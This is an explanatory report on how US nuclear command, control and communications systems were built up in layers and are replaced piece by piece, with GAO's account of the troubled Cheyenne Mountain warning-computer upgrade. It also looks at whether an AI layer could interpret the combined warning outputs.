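# Integrating legacy nuclear command systems, and whether AI can interpret their combined outputs

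## What is nuclear command, control and communications made of?

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the people, equipment and procedures through which a head of government receives warning of an attack, decides how to respond and directs nuclear forces. Every state with nuclear weapons has some form of NC3, but the systems differ a good deal. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes vast Cold War networks in the United States and Russia, a much simpler one in China, which has little old hardware to work around, and smaller, more centralised systems in India and Pakistan. Most of the public evidence concerns the American system.

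American officials distinguish nuclear command and control, the president's exercise of authority over nuclear weapons, from NC3, the means of exercising it. *Air Force Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3)* (2019), an instruction binding on U.S. Air Force personnel, lists those means as facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and personnel. Procedures and personnel matter as well as hardware. When a warning comes in, for example, people at a command centre call the sensor site on a voice line to ask whether the reading is good.

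The Pentagon sorts the work into five functions. In plainer words than the official ones, they are these:

- Situation monitoring is the gathering, assessment and passing-on of information about friendly forces, hostile forces and events. A satellite picks up a missile launch and a ground station reports it.
- Planning is the drafting and revision of plans for using nuclear weapons. Staff officers work out in peacetime which weapon could destroy a particular bunker.
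- Decision-making covers assessment, review and consultation when leaders consider using or moving nuclear weapons. The president joins an emergency conference call with the Secretary of Defense and senior commanders.
- Force direction is the preparation, sending and authentication of orders, including orders to stop. A command post transmits a coded message, and a missile crew checks that it is genuine.
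- Force management is the assignment, training, deployment, maintenance and supply of the forces before, during and after a crisis. A maintenance team takes a missile off alert to replace a worn part.

Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, expect the five functions to become hard to separate in a crisis, when leaders and operators have little time to reconcile conflicting inputs. This seems right. An officer who judges that a satellite report is probably false is formally monitoring the situation, but has also settled much of the decision.

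### Always and never

Nuclear command, control and communications must meet two requirements, which specialists call "always/never". Forces must always be able to carry out a presidential launch order, whatever the conditions, and nuclear weapons must never launch or detonate by accident or without the president's authority.

Most measures that serve one of the two halves weaken the other. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a check on whether an order is genuine passes 999 genuine orders in a thousand and one forged order in a hundred. Three such checks in a row, if they fail independently, cut a forged order's chance of passing to one in a million, but they also stop about three genuine orders in a thousand, where a single check stops one. Extra channels have the opposite effect. If one radio link delivers an order nine times in ten, two independent links deliver it 99 times in a hundred,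 but a false order could then come through either link, so engineers have to guard both.

Warning has the same difficulty. If commanders act on weak evidence, they will miss fewer real attacks but believe more false alarms, and requiring strong evidence has the opposite effect. Better sensors or better interpretation can reduce both kinds of error, but the trade-off remains, and someone has to decide how much evidence to require.

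In practice, "always" means a high percentage. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a June 2020 testing instruction from US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command responsible for NC3 as a whole. Under the instruction, connectivity of 99 per cent over a year is fully satisfactory for the radio link between launch-control aircraft and missile silos, and anything below 96 per cent is unacceptable. The instruction also requires the armed services to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid order and complete every step in time. STRATCOM does not multiply that probability into its estimate of whether a weapon will reach its target, and Hayes concludes that the overall probability of "always" is unknown. That may go slightly too far. The figure is certainly unknown to the public, but the test results are classified and STRATCOM withheld parts of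 the instruction, so someone inside may well have calculated it.

### From a satellite to a president, and from a president to a submarine

Cortino and Murphy sort the parts of NC3 into four groups, which in plain terms are sensors, command posts, communications and forces.

The sensors are mainly infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a rising missile, and large ground radars, which track it later in flight. The radars are in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom.

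The command posts include the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and STRATCOM's Global Operations Center in Nebraska. Because an enemy could destroy both, there are also two kinds of command aircraft: the E-4B, a modified Boeing 747 that can carry the president or the Secretary of Defense, and the E-6B, a modified Boeing 707. Public sources disagree on how ready the E-4B is. Cortino and Murphy write that at least one of the four is always in the air. *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Pentagon's 2020 handbook on nuclear matters, states that one is always ready to take off within minutes. The official account is more likely to be right, particularly because General Stephen Davis, who commands the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles, told the Senate that the main concern with the fleet of four is keeping enough of these old aircraft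 available (Davis (2026), *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces*).

Communications range from ordinary telephone lines and undersea cables to satellites that can keep working through the effects of a nuclear explosion. Pentagon planners divide the architecture into a layer for day-to-day business and a layer they call the "thin line", which has to keep the president, the Secretary of Defense and the main commanders in contact under all conditions, including nuclear war. The forces are the land-based missiles, missile submarines and bombers, or at least their crews and receiving equipment.

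The Department of Defense divides its handling of an overseas missile launch into four steps. In the surveillance step, a satellite detects the missile's heat within minutes of liftoff, and a ground station processes the signal and reports it. In the correlation step, a centre combines the report with those of other sensors and with intelligence. In the warning step, automated displays show the event and staff confirm it by voice with the sensor sites. A radar may by now have detected the missile too, which matters because the United States looks for detection by two sensors that work on different physical principles (dual phenomenology). In the assessment step, the commander of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America, weighs the sensor data and judges whether an attack is in progress. That judgement goes to the president, the Secretary of Defense and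 the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff over an emergency conference line. An intercontinental missile arrives in less than thirty minutes, and the president has only the time left after these steps to deliberate.

Only the president can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, though he may consult advisers and allies first. His decision goes to the National Military Command Center, or to an alternative center if that has been destroyed. The center sends the order as an emergency action message, which is coded and has a fixed format. Submarines on patrol are hard to reach because seawater blocks most radio, but an E-6B aircraft can relay the message at very low frequency, using long waves that penetrate some way below the surface. The crew must receive the message, decode it, check that it is valid and authentic, and release the weapon's coded lock if it has one, all within a time limit.

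An order has to arrive exactly as it was sent, but a warning report is supposed to change on its way to the president. At each step, people and machines filter it, combine it with other reports and add a judgement, so the president receives a conclusion rather than the satellite's original heat measurements. Interpretation, whether by AI or people, is therefore almost entirely a part of handling warning reports.

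### How many parts there are

Nuclear command, control and communications is usually said to consist of 250 systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a short briefing for members of Congress, refers to "what some estimate as 250" separate ground, space and airborne systems, spread across the armed services, the combatant commands and other parts of the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025).

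This number is not very reliable. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) still put the estimate at 204 systems on 1 May 2025, but by 15 August it had been changed to 250 in an otherwise identical sentence. The 46 extra systems were not built in those fifteen weeks, so the difference must come from who was counting or what they counted.

A second figure, 62, comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (15 August 2017) gives it as the number of component systems in the Air Force's "NC3 Weapon System". The U.S. Air Force defines that system as its own radios, terminals, messaging and conferencing equipment. The definition excludes early warning radars and planning systems, and communications satellites count only as "external dependencies".

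The two figures therefore measure different things. GAO reported that the Air Force funds about 70 per cent of the department's NC3 systems, and 70 per cent of 250 is 175, nearly three times 62.

There is no exact public inventory of the NC3 system's parts, and the obvious reason is secrecy. The system's full official definition is classified. The reference list in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3)* (2014) includes a secret directive on "Critical Nuclear Command and Control (NC2) Equipment and Facilities", which suggests that some official list exists. When STRATCOM released its testing instruction to the Nautilus Institute, the research group that Hayes directs, it withheld some unclassified passages, saying that a reader who combined them could infer classified relationships. A complete list of parts could allow the same kind of inference.

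Even declassification would not produce a single correct number of NC3 systems, because the count depends on definitions. Most NC3 systems, as GAO noted, serve conventional forces as well as nuclear ones, so whoever counts them has to decide whether to include a satellite that carries mostly ordinary military traffic. They also have to decide whether a constellation of satellites is one system or several, and whether a bomber is part of NC3 or only its radio is.

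### A system of systems

Since at least 2014 the official definition has described NC3 as a "system of systems", meaning a whole made of systems that can also work alone and have their own owners, budgets and schedules. An airliner is not a system of systems, despite its many parts, because one manufacturer decides how the parts fit together and when the design changes.

No single authority controls all of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). In 2018 the Secretary of Defense made the commander of U.S. Strategic Command (STRATCOM) the lead for the whole enterprise, responsible for its requirements and engineering. But SpaceNews reported that STRATCOM has no authority to buy anything, and that the individual services acquire the hardware and software. The U.S. Air Force lists the Joint Staff, the other services, the National Security Agency and the White House Military Office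 among the outside parties involved in its own share of NC3. Many parts of NC3 also have other uses. For instance, some of the warning radars are also used for missile defence.

The parts of NC3 have separate schedules as well as separate owners. The Air Force received its first E-4 aircraft in the 1970s, and the Navy received its first E-6 in 1989. The current hardened communications satellites date from 2010 onwards and the infrared satellites from 2011. Replacements for all of these will also arrive at different times. Because NC3 has to work at every moment, including during an attack, its owners can't switch it off to install a new system. They replace it a part at a time, running old and new equipment side by side.

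The remaining mark of a system of systems is behaviour that no single part shows. For example, the aircraft, the radio and the code can get an order from the president to a submerged submarine only by working together. Even the people in charge can find the whole system hard to explain. General John Hyten, then STRATCOM's commander, told Congress in March 2019 that he had not once lost connectivity with the nuclear force in 27 months, then added, "I really can't effectively explain that to you." In the testimony, which Hayes quotes, he said this was because the system had come together fifty years earlier along different pathways and structures. The record is impressive, but it comes from peacetime, and it is difficult to say under what conditions a system would fail if nobody can explain why it works.

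### Machine learning and language models

Most older military software follows rules that a programmer wrote, such as raising an alert if a signal exceeds a certain level for a certain time. In machine learning, developers instead give a program many examples, such as infrared recordings labeled to show whether they contain a missile. An automatic procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels, a process called training. The finished program, or model, gives answers about new data, often with a score for how likely each answer is. It can pick up patterns that no programmer could have written out, but its "rules" are millions or billions of numbers, which an engineer cannot read line by line like ordinary code.

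A large language model is a machine-learning model trained on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Further training enables it to answer questions, summarise documents and write software. Many current models also accept images and operate other programs. Language models write fluently whether or not what they write is true, so fluency is a poor guide to accuracy.

An AI layer is machine-learning software that reads the outputs of many component systems and prepares a combined picture for people. It could, for example, use a classifier for sensor signals and a language model to draft the summary. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to enter NC3 mainly in warning and decision support, where information flows from satellites to the president. An AI layer there would also be another component system, with its own owner, budget and update schedule.

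## Why are the parts replaced one at a time over decades?

Nobody designed American nuclear command, control and communications as a whole. Cortino and Murphy describe a "patchwork" that grew over decades, mostly through separate programmes run by separate military communities. It has several causes, so a reform that addresses only one, such as divided ownership, leaves the others in place.

### New threats and new layers

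Missile warning is the clearest case. In the mid-1950s the main threat was Soviet bombers, so the United States and Canada built the Distant Early Warning Line, 57 radar stations around the Arctic Circle. By the time it was finished in 1957, the Soviet Union had developed an intercontinental missile, which the Arctic radars could not detect. The U.S. Air Force responded with a second set of radars, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, completed in 1961, and added infrared satellites, the Defense Support Program, in the 1970s. In the 1980s the Reagan administration doubted that the system would survive a large nuclear war, so it paid for mobile command posts, GPS satellites and better protection against electromagnetic pulse, the burst of energy from a nuclear explosion that can disable electronics.

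New layers seldom made old ones unnecessary. The Soviet Union still had bombers after it built missiles, so bomber warning was still needed. Satellites could not replace radars because the United States wants confirmation from both. Individual parts are replaced, as when the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) began to replace the Defense Support Program satellites in 2011, but the layer remains, and new threats tend to lead to more layers.

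The Pentagon's Space Development Agency is building a layer of missile-tracking satellites in low orbit to work alongside the next high-orbit warning satellites. GAO (2026) reports that the agency plans to award contracts for a new batch every two years and to replace each batch about five years after launch, so the layer will always contain several generations. The high-orbit satellites may be temporary too. In 2024, before any of them had flown, Frank Calvelli, then in charge of the Air Force's space purchases, told Congress that they were a "bridge" to a network in low and medium orbits.

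### Duplication on purpose

Engineers also add parts that do the same job as existing ones, because an enemy might destroy any single part. The E-6B aircraft's main task is to relay orders to submarines, but the E-4B can also do this through a 15,000-foot trailing wire (Cenciotti, 2026, *Here's How The E-4B Nightwatch Talks To Submarines*). Another backup was the Emergency Rocket Communications System of 1961. If leaders had no other way to send launch codes, a long-range missile would carry up a transmitter to broadcast them.

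This duplication makes the system hard to simplify later. An auditor who finds three ways to reach a submarine cannot conclude that two are waste. Before removing one, someone would have to show that the other two would not fail together in a war, and peacetime experience provides little evidence about that. Cortino and Murphy conclude that redundancy and dispersal made the system more resilient but also more complicated.

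### Postponed spending

After the Cold War, Washington turned to counterterrorism and the armed services put off replacing nuclear equipment. Command and communications equipment was easy to neglect. It consists largely of underground cables, computers and links that nobody sees at an air show, as Heather Penney of the Mitchell Institute, an air-power think tank, points out in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. An older item in the same magazine reports examples of this neglect. GAO found that the Pentagon had deferred satellite terminals for its bombers by several years and had not yet funded the later stages of some other programmes.

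The system's good record also weakened the case for spending. General Anthony Cotton, who then commanded STRATCOM, recalled the usual objection at an event transcribed in CSIS's *Sea, Land, Air, and NC3* (2024): "wait, it works now, so why do you need it repaired?" At the same event he apologised that leaders thirty years earlier had not staggered the replacement of missiles, submarines and bombers. He was speaking of the weapons, but the same reasoning applies to their command equipment. If the services buy many things in one period and then postpone replacing them, they wear out together and the services must pay for all the replacements at once.

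### Divided ownership

Cotton had been responsible for the Air Force's share of the architecture in his previous post, and he said that even explaining it was difficult. When he took over STRATCOM in December 2022, he counted 110 people across the government who "thought they had a vote". He called a meeting in Omaha and told them not to come unless they could make decisions for their organisations.

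The resulting roadmap sorted the work into what the forces need now, within five years, and later. Cotton chose these periods because the Pentagon budgets in five-year blocks, and each service wanted to know which block it would have to pay in. The periods sensibly match the budget process, but they also favour projects that fit inside one service's budget. A service that buys a radio gets the benefit itself, but if it spends the same money on making the radio work with another service's satellite, much of the benefit goes to someone else. Kari Bingen, a former Pentagon official who interviewed Cotton at the event, remarked that "no one likes to fund integration".

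### No gap in service

Even a single owner with unlimited money would have to keep the system running while replacing it. Chris Adams, who runs Northrop Grumman's strategic space business, compares the work to crossing playground rings, where a child takes hold of the next ring before letting go of the last. Northrop Grumman is the main contractor for several of the replacements, so Adams has an interest in the matter, but the comparison is a good one. Until the new equipment is proven, the old equipment still needs crews, spare parts and repairs, and every connected system has to work with both.

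### The current replacements

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, gives the latest public dates for most of the main programmes. GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (2026) covers the retirement of the Minuteman III missile. The remaining dates come from the Congressional Research Service and from Cortino and Murphy.

| Job | Old part | New part | Latest public dates |
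|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared missile warning | SBIRS satellites, from 2011 | Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared (Next-Gen OPIR) | First high-orbit launch no earlier than October 2026; polar launches in September 2028 and September 2030 |
| Hardened communications | Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF) satellites, from 2010 | Evolved Strategic SATCOM | In development; the Congressional Research Service gives no launch date |
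| Airborne command centre for national leaders | E-4B, from the 1970s | E-4C | In operation in the mid to late 2030s |
| Relay to submarines | E-6B, from 1989 | E-130J | Production decision about a year late; E-6B to fly until fiscal 2038 |
| Land-based missiles | Minuteman III, about 50 years old | Sentinel | First launch from a silo in spring 2030; in service in the early 2030s; Minuteman III possibly kept through 2050 |

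These dates change often, usually to later ones. In June 2025, Breaking Defense's *First Next-Gen OPIR missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (2025) reported that the first of the new infrared satellites had slipped from late 2025 to March 2026 at the earliest. Lockheed Martin finished the satellite in January 2026, but by then a crowded launch schedule had pushed the launch back another seven months. GAO found no slack left in the schedule for either of the two high-orbit satellites.

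The longest overlap is between the two missiles. If Sentinel enters service in the early 2030s and Minuteman III stays until 2050, the Air Force will run both for nearly twenty years. An E-4C that enters service in 2036 would have to reach Minuteman crews for as long as fourteen years, although the aircraft is about sixty years newer than the missile. Similarly, the Air Force is replacing the equipment that lets the E-6B, an old aircraft, launch land-based missiles. The new version will also work with Sentinel, which is not yet finished.

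Each overlap multiplies the combinations that engineers have to test. In a simplified case, an order to a missile crew might start on an E-4B or an E-4C, pass through an old or a new communications satellite, and end at a Minuteman III or a Sentinel. That makes eight routes (2 × 2 × 2), compared with one if all three parts were replaced on the same day.

Parts that must work together can also arrive years apart. In February 2024, more than thirteen years after the first AEHF launch, Cotton told Congress that the constellation was complete but that the command-post terminals needed to use it were only "nearing fully-fielded status". The Space Force was already developing the satellites' successors, which will have to work with those terminals or need new ones. According to Defense Daily, GAO also warned early on that the ground system for the new infrared satellites might not be ready when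 the first satellite was.

Anyone who builds an AI layer will have to plan for the same overlaps. In 2030, software that reads infrared warnings would probably receive them from both SBIRS and Next-Gen OPIR, and its owners would have to retest it whenever the mix changed.

### The E-6B: one aircraft, two missions

Replacing one part can produce two, as with the E-6B, which does two jobs that began in different services. One is the Navy's "Take Charge and Move Out" mission, or TACAMO, which relays orders to missile submarines. The other is the Airborne Command Post, nicknamed "Looking Glass", which keeps control of the land-based missiles if an attack destroys the control centres on the ground. TWZ's *Navy Doomsday Plane Fleet To Almost Double In Size With New E-130Js* explains that the E-6B can also start a Minuteman launch from the air.

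Looking Glass was originally an Air Force mission. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Air Force Moving to Take Navy’s ‘Looking Glass’ Mission* (2026), the Air Force kept at least one EC-135 aircraft in the air for it at all times from 1961 to 1990. In 1998 the Navy's E-6 fleet, which was then being upgraded to E-6Bs, took over the mission in addition to its existing work.

The Navy chose its next aircraft, the E-130J, a modified C-130J-30 transport, for TACAMO alone. Breaking Defense quotes the explanation that "the services' interests have since diverged." Weight may also be an obstacle to a shared aircraft. GAO reports that contractors are already trimming the existing communications equipment so that the smaller airframe can carry it.

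That left Looking Glass without a future aircraft. In December 2025 the Air Force began to take the mission back and announced a programme called "Looking Glass-Next". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Starting to Ramp Up Development of New NC3 Aircraft* reported in spring 2026 that the service planned to settle its purchasing strategy by September and might buy a new aircraft or add the mission to one already in development. General Davis, whose command will receive the mission, said in an interview for TWZ's *New E-4C Doomsday Plane Could Take On Airborne ICBM Launcher Role* that the mission might join the E-4C programme but nobody had decided.

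The defence act for fiscal 2026 limits some Air Force funds, including part of the secretary's travel budget, until the service explains how it will keep the mission going. Defense-Aerospace's *Congress Demands Answers on the Future of the Airborne Command Post* (2025) notes that Congress asks in the act about a C-130J-30 option, which would put both missions on the same type of airframe again, though in separate fleets. Congress also asks how Looking Glass will connect to another Air Force project, the Secondary Launch Platform Airborne.

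Meanwhile the E-6B has to keep flying. Cortino and Murphy expect the E-130J to replace it in the late 2020s, which looks too early. *U.S. Navy Receives First C-130J-30 for TACAMO Program* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the Navy received the first transport for conversion only in October 2026. The Navy is also extending the E-6B's life to fiscal 2038 and buying improvements for it. Defence Blog's *U.S. Navy upgrades E-6B comms while its replacement takes shape* describes a May 2026 notice for work to fit a new high-frequency radio.

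The number of aircraft types depends on the Air Force's choice. Today there are two types of command aircraft, the E-4B and the E-6B. If Looking Glass moves to the E-4C, there will eventually be two again, with the jobs divided differently. If it gets its own aircraft, there will be three, and as many as five types could be flying at once during the changeover in the 2030s. Both services have reasonable motives, since the Navy wants an aircraft suited to submarines and the Air Force wants control over the launch of its own missiles. But they are undoing a merger that lasted more than a quarter of a century, and the replacement for half of the E-6B's work started years after the replacement for the other half.

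### Attempts at central control

Congress and the Pentagon have tried three times since 2013 to coordinate the parts. The defence act for fiscal 2014 created the Council on Oversight of the National Leadership Command, Control, and Communications System. When STRATCOM became the lead for the enterprise in 2018, members of Congress wrote that they expected "clear improvements in lines of authority and decision-making". The defence act for fiscal 2024 created a single budget category for nuclear command, control and communications and required a yearly assessment of that spending.

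In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that sustaining and modernising these systems would cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034, or about $15 billion a year. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon asked for $1.8 billion for the E-4C, $1.3 billion for Evolved Strategic SATCOM and $1.2 billion for the TACAMO replacement.

The reforms have probably helped. Cotton would have found it harder to call his meeting in Omaha without STRATCOM's new role, and Cortino and Murphy think the role has reduced the confusion over who is responsible. But they also find that the components are at different stages of development, with delays and cost overruns.

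GAO's recent findings suggest that the Pentagon still lacks planning for the timing of one part relative to another. For the low-orbit tracking satellites, it follows progress through its contractors' separate schedules and has no schedule for the whole system. For the change from Minuteman III to Sentinel, the Air Force had no plan for managing the risks of running one missile while building the other, although GAO calls it the most complex project the service has ever undertaken. A council can discuss timing, and a budget category can make the spending visible, but STRATCOM does not buy the equipment, and nothing in the public record shows that it can make one service wait or hurry for another.

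### Gradual or wholesale replacement

Replacing parts gradually has drawbacks that make building a new system from scratch look attractive for the United States. Every new part has to fit the old parts around it, so old designs carry over into new equipment. The high-orbit Next-Gen OPIR satellites, for example, lack the modular design that the Pentagon now prefers, because their builders started from an inherited design. Major weapon programmes also take more than twelve years on average to deliver a first capability, according to GAO, which is long enough for their assumptions to go out of date. Cotton said that the plans for new missiles, submarines and bombers reflected the world of 2010.

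Keeping the old equipment running is also costly. Cotton compared it to a car from the 1960s, which cannot diagnose its own faults and so needs many hours of a mechanic's time. Some of the equipment is also in limited supply. The Air Force fires several Minuteman III missiles a year to check that they work, and GAO warns that the service may have to find parts for another two decades of these tests.

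The record of wholesale replacement is discouraging. Sentinel is the closest example in the nuclear forces, because it replaces the missile along with more than 600 silos, command bunkers and other facilities. The Air Force estimates it will cost at least $141 billion, and in January 2024 the programme broke the legal limit on cost growth, which forced a review. By early 2026 its programmers had written only about 18 per cent of the software. GAO counts Sentinel among "megaprojects", very large projects that often miss their original goals.

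The ground system for GPS is a more exact test, because the Space Force meant to replace the old control software completely. It accepted the new system, OCX, from the contractor Raytheon in July 2025. Engineers then tested OCX with the rest of GPS and found extensive problems, and the Space Force cancelled it in April 2026. The Space Force will improve the old system instead, which is possible only because it kept that system running. This does not show that gradual upgrades succeed, since the improved version does not exist yet, but it does show that an overlap between old and new systems provides a fallback if the replacement fails.

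Using old and new equipment side by side may also protect against a common fault. If every radio, satellite and terminal came from one design effort, a single design mistake could disable all of them. Equipment from different decades is less likely to share that mistake, although it may share other weaknesses, such as dependence on the same power supply.

On balance, the case for gradual replacement is stronger. Replacing everything at once would require leaders to trust a complete system that nobody had used in a crisis. That justifies running old and new parts side by side, but it does not excuse the lack of a common schedule. The Pentagon could keep the old system running and still decide the order in which to replace the parts, or agree on the connections between them before each service buys its own half. Divided ownership explains its failure to do so more than the ban on gaps in operation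 does.

### Other nuclear-armed states

Much less is publicly known about how other countries replace their systems. Russia has to keep its Cold War network in service, so it presumably faces the same overlaps. China can design more of its system from scratch, while India and Pakistan probably have fewer owners to reconcile. These are inferences from Saltini and colleagues' outlines of each system. There are few public audits like GAO's outside the United States, and without them it is hard to know whether a simpler system is easier to replace.

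## What goes wrong when separately built parts are joined?

The 250 systems usually attributed to NC3 could form 31,125 different pairs (250 × 249 / 2). The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of systems, and a 251st system would add 250. Any two systems that exchange data need an interface, an agreement on the format, timing and meaning of that data, and no organisation could design and test 31,125 interfaces.

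Most of the pairs have nothing to exchange. A bomber's radio, for example, has no use for raw radar data from Greenland. Engineers also reduce the number of links by sending all messages through one central switch, so that 250 systems need only 250 links. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1992) describes a plan of this kind for NORAD's command centre in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. A single switch would receive the sensors' reports and route each one to the computer that needed it.

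Connecting systems through a hub simplifies the wiring, but two systems with no direct link can still affect each other through the switch they share. If space-tracking data fill the switch, a missile warning may have to wait, and engineers who test each link separately will not see this delay. It appears only when many parts are busy at once, which in a warning system probably means during an attack. Some faults also occur only when three systems interact, and 250 systems contain about 2.6 million possible groups of three.

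### The Cheyenne Mountain upgrade

The best-documented attempt to join separately built parts of NC3 is the replacement of the computers at Cheyenne Mountain, on which GAO issued eleven reports between 1988 and 1994. These computers are the core of Integrated Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment (ITW/AA), the system the US and Canada use to combine sensor reports and judge whether an attack is under way.

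By the early 1980s NORAD's computers had produced several false alarms and were hard to maintain. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1986) describes components so old that the manufacturer no longer sold spare parts, so NORAD made its own or took them from retired machines. The software for missile warning, air defence and staff support was also poorly separated. It all ran on the same processor, and many changes took 18 to 24 months.

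It was sensible, then, to want separate computers for separate missions. In 1981 the Air Force began five acquisitions:

| Subsystem | Job |
|---|---|
| Survivable Communications Integration System (SCIS) | Send missile warnings from the sensors over several kinds of link at once |
| Communications System Segment Replacement (the message switch) | Receive messages, check that they are complete and route them |
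| Command Center Processing and Display System Replacement (the missile-warning computer) | Process and display data on ballistic missiles |
| Space Defense Operations Center 4 (SPADOC 4) | Track objects in orbit and warn of threats to satellites |
| Granite Sentry | Process air-defence data and display air, missile and space warnings together |

Separating the missions made each computer easier to change, but it moved much of the old complexity into the connections between them. News of a missile launch would reach four of the five subsystems, so four sets of builders had to make compatible choices.

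The Air Force expected to finish all five in 1987 for $968 million. In July 1989, GAO's *Attack Warning* reported that no phase of any of them was operational, although the Air Force had declared two early phases ready a few months earlier. The Air Force had accepted the first part of SPADOC 4 even though it fell short on 16 of its 23 required functions.

Later in 1989 the Air Force merged the five acquisitions into one programme, added a backup site in Nebraska and promised to finish by December 1995 for $1.58 billion. By September 1994, according to GAO's *Attack Warning* (1994), the programme was eight years late and $792 million over its original budget, and the Air Force expected to need three more years.

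Meanwhile the old computers had to keep running beside the new ones, which cost an extra $22 million a year. The Air Force had declared three of the new subsystems ready for initial use, but its own testers found that none met users' requirements. The message switch often took too long to relay critical warnings and sometimes failed to relay them at all.

### Speed and capacity

In one mismatch, SPADOC 4 needed to send data to the message switch at 30 frames a second (a frame is a block of data sent as one unit), but the switch could process only three. After a minute, 1,620 frames would be waiting, and the switch would need another nine minutes to process them even if nothing else arrived. A computer can store only a limited number of waiting frames before it has to drop some. GAO reported that in tests, data either disappeared or took unacceptably long to get through.

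This was space-tracking data, for which nine minutes may not be critical. But the same switch handled nearly all messages inside the mountain, including missile warnings, for which nine minutes would be a large part of the time available.

GAO had first reported the problem in 1988. The Air Force's solution, faster computers and disks for the switch, would not be fully in place until 1996. The problem arose because the builders had planned for different workloads. In 1989, GAO found that subsystems were even using different attack scenarios. A builder who expects a small raid will reasonably buy a smaller computer than one who expects a large raid, and each computer can then pass its own tests.

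The Mitre Corporation, an engineering contractor, modelled the message traffic in nine attack scenarios and found that the switch could not handle the load in any of them. Mitre proposed a set of rules called flow control, under which the switch would process important messages first, take new messages before old ones, treat large raids specially and store whatever it could not yet process. With these rules the modelled load became manageable. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1991) cautions that the model left out some sources of data, such as mobile ground stations, and that nobody yet knew how much extra work flow control itself would create.

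Flow control is a reasonable response to overload, but in a heavy attack people further along would receive only some of the reports. An officer or an AI layer would need to be told that the switch was holding others back.

The switch still could not process every message, so the Air Force moved some of the work to the missile-warning computer. That computer's design had not changed, but the added work exceeded its capacity, and it needed an upgrade costing between $5 million and $6 million.

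Other parts of the warning system had similar trouble. After four years of work, the contractor for SCIS had not delivered a system that could process sensor data fast enough. The Pentagon argued in 1991 that the contractor was responsible for meeting the requirement, but a year later GAO reported that the government was paying to replace the computers for the second time. The cost of SCIS rose from $142 million to $234 million. In air defence, GAO found that a long-range radar could track up to 150 aircraft but sent only 50 tracks to the computer that used them.

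### Meaning

When joined parts interpret messages differently, the problem is harder to notice than a mismatch in speed, because every message can still arrive intact and on time. For example, a sensor site that detects a possible threat sends a message to Cheyenne Mountain. Messages from two sites about the same threat are stronger evidence than a message from one. But GAO reported that under certain circumstances SPADOC 4 and the missile-warning computer might treat the messages as redundant and discard all but one.

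Discarding duplicates is a reasonable rule because SCIS was supposed to send the same warning over several links at once, so that one copy would get through if an enemy destroyed the other links. A receiver that counted every copy as a new report would greatly overstate how certain the warning was. The receiving computer therefore has to distinguish one report that arrives twice from two reports that agree. It can do this only if each message carries its provenance (a record of which sensor made the observation, and when) and both ends interpret that record in the same way. GAO did not publish the exact cause of the fault, but a mismatch in how the two ends interpreted provenance seems likely.

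If a computer discards the second report, the people who assess the attack see an unconfirmed warning. Better analysis by an officer or an AI layer later in the chain would not help, because the confirming report would already be gone.

Differences of meaning also existed before the upgrade. In 1986 NORAD used one computer system for warning data, while the Pentagon's command centre, its alternate and the bomber and missile command in Nebraska used another. GAO warned that because the two systems processed and displayed the data differently, they could produce different assessments of the same nuclear attack and cause "some momentary confusion" about its size. Details remained classified. The new missile-warning computer was supposed to fix this by giving all four centres a standard system, which was a good reason for the upgrade despite the problems that followed.

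### Software and security

Other incompatibilities did little harm until someone tried to change or connect a part. The builders had tailored their software to the computers they had chosen. When the Air Force moved SCIS from computers made by Tolerant to ones made by Digital Equipment Corporation, the new version needed 341,000 lines of code, of which only 155,000 (45 per cent) could be reused from the old version. The Air Force had never asked for software that was easier to move. In the specification for the missile-warning computer, the section on moving software to other machines read "not applicable".

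The Air Force had also bought computers before it knew how much work they would have to do. It spent $24 million replacing the first SPADOC 4 computers, and GAO put the cost of upgrading the SCIS computers at more than $28 million. Including the missile-warning computer, the three corrections total at least $57 million.

The contractors also handled security differently. The SPADOC 4 contractor wrote protective functions into the application software, while the Granite Sentry contractor relied on a commercial operating system. Either approach might be adequate for a computer that works alone, but when two computers exchange secret data, each depends on checks that the other may make differently or not at all. GAO warned that the connected system might not provide the protection it needed.

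### GAO's diagnosis and the Air Force's reasons

GAO called the programme "an example of how not to build a system" and attributed these problems mainly to the lack of an overall architecture. GAO used the term to mean a plan made before anyone buys equipment. The plan defines what each part must do, what information the parts exchange, how much of it and how fast, and which standards they share for software, databases and security. Each subsystem had its own detailed specification, but GAO argued that even together these could not replace an architecture, because none described the system as a whole.

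An Air Force official explained that when the service merged the five acquisitions in 1989, it did not develop an architecture because any resulting changes to the subsystems would have been costly and caused delay. This was probably true, but it was true because the Air Force had waited eight years. It ended up paying for many of the changes anyway, one at a time, after the equipment had failed to perform.

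Its case on communications protocols, the rules by which computers exchange messages, was better. In January 1988 the Air Force adopted a common set called Open Systems Interconnection, but in August it postponed the change until after the new subsystems were running. The Pentagon cited operational, cost and schedule risks, and pointed out that the existing protocol was well proven and the new standard was still being revised. An early estimate was that the conversion would cost $26 million and cause a year's delay. A later study put the cost at $9 million if the formats were translated automatically, but GAO objected that this covered only two of the subsystems. GAO also thought it wasteful to build in protocols that the Air Force planned to discard.

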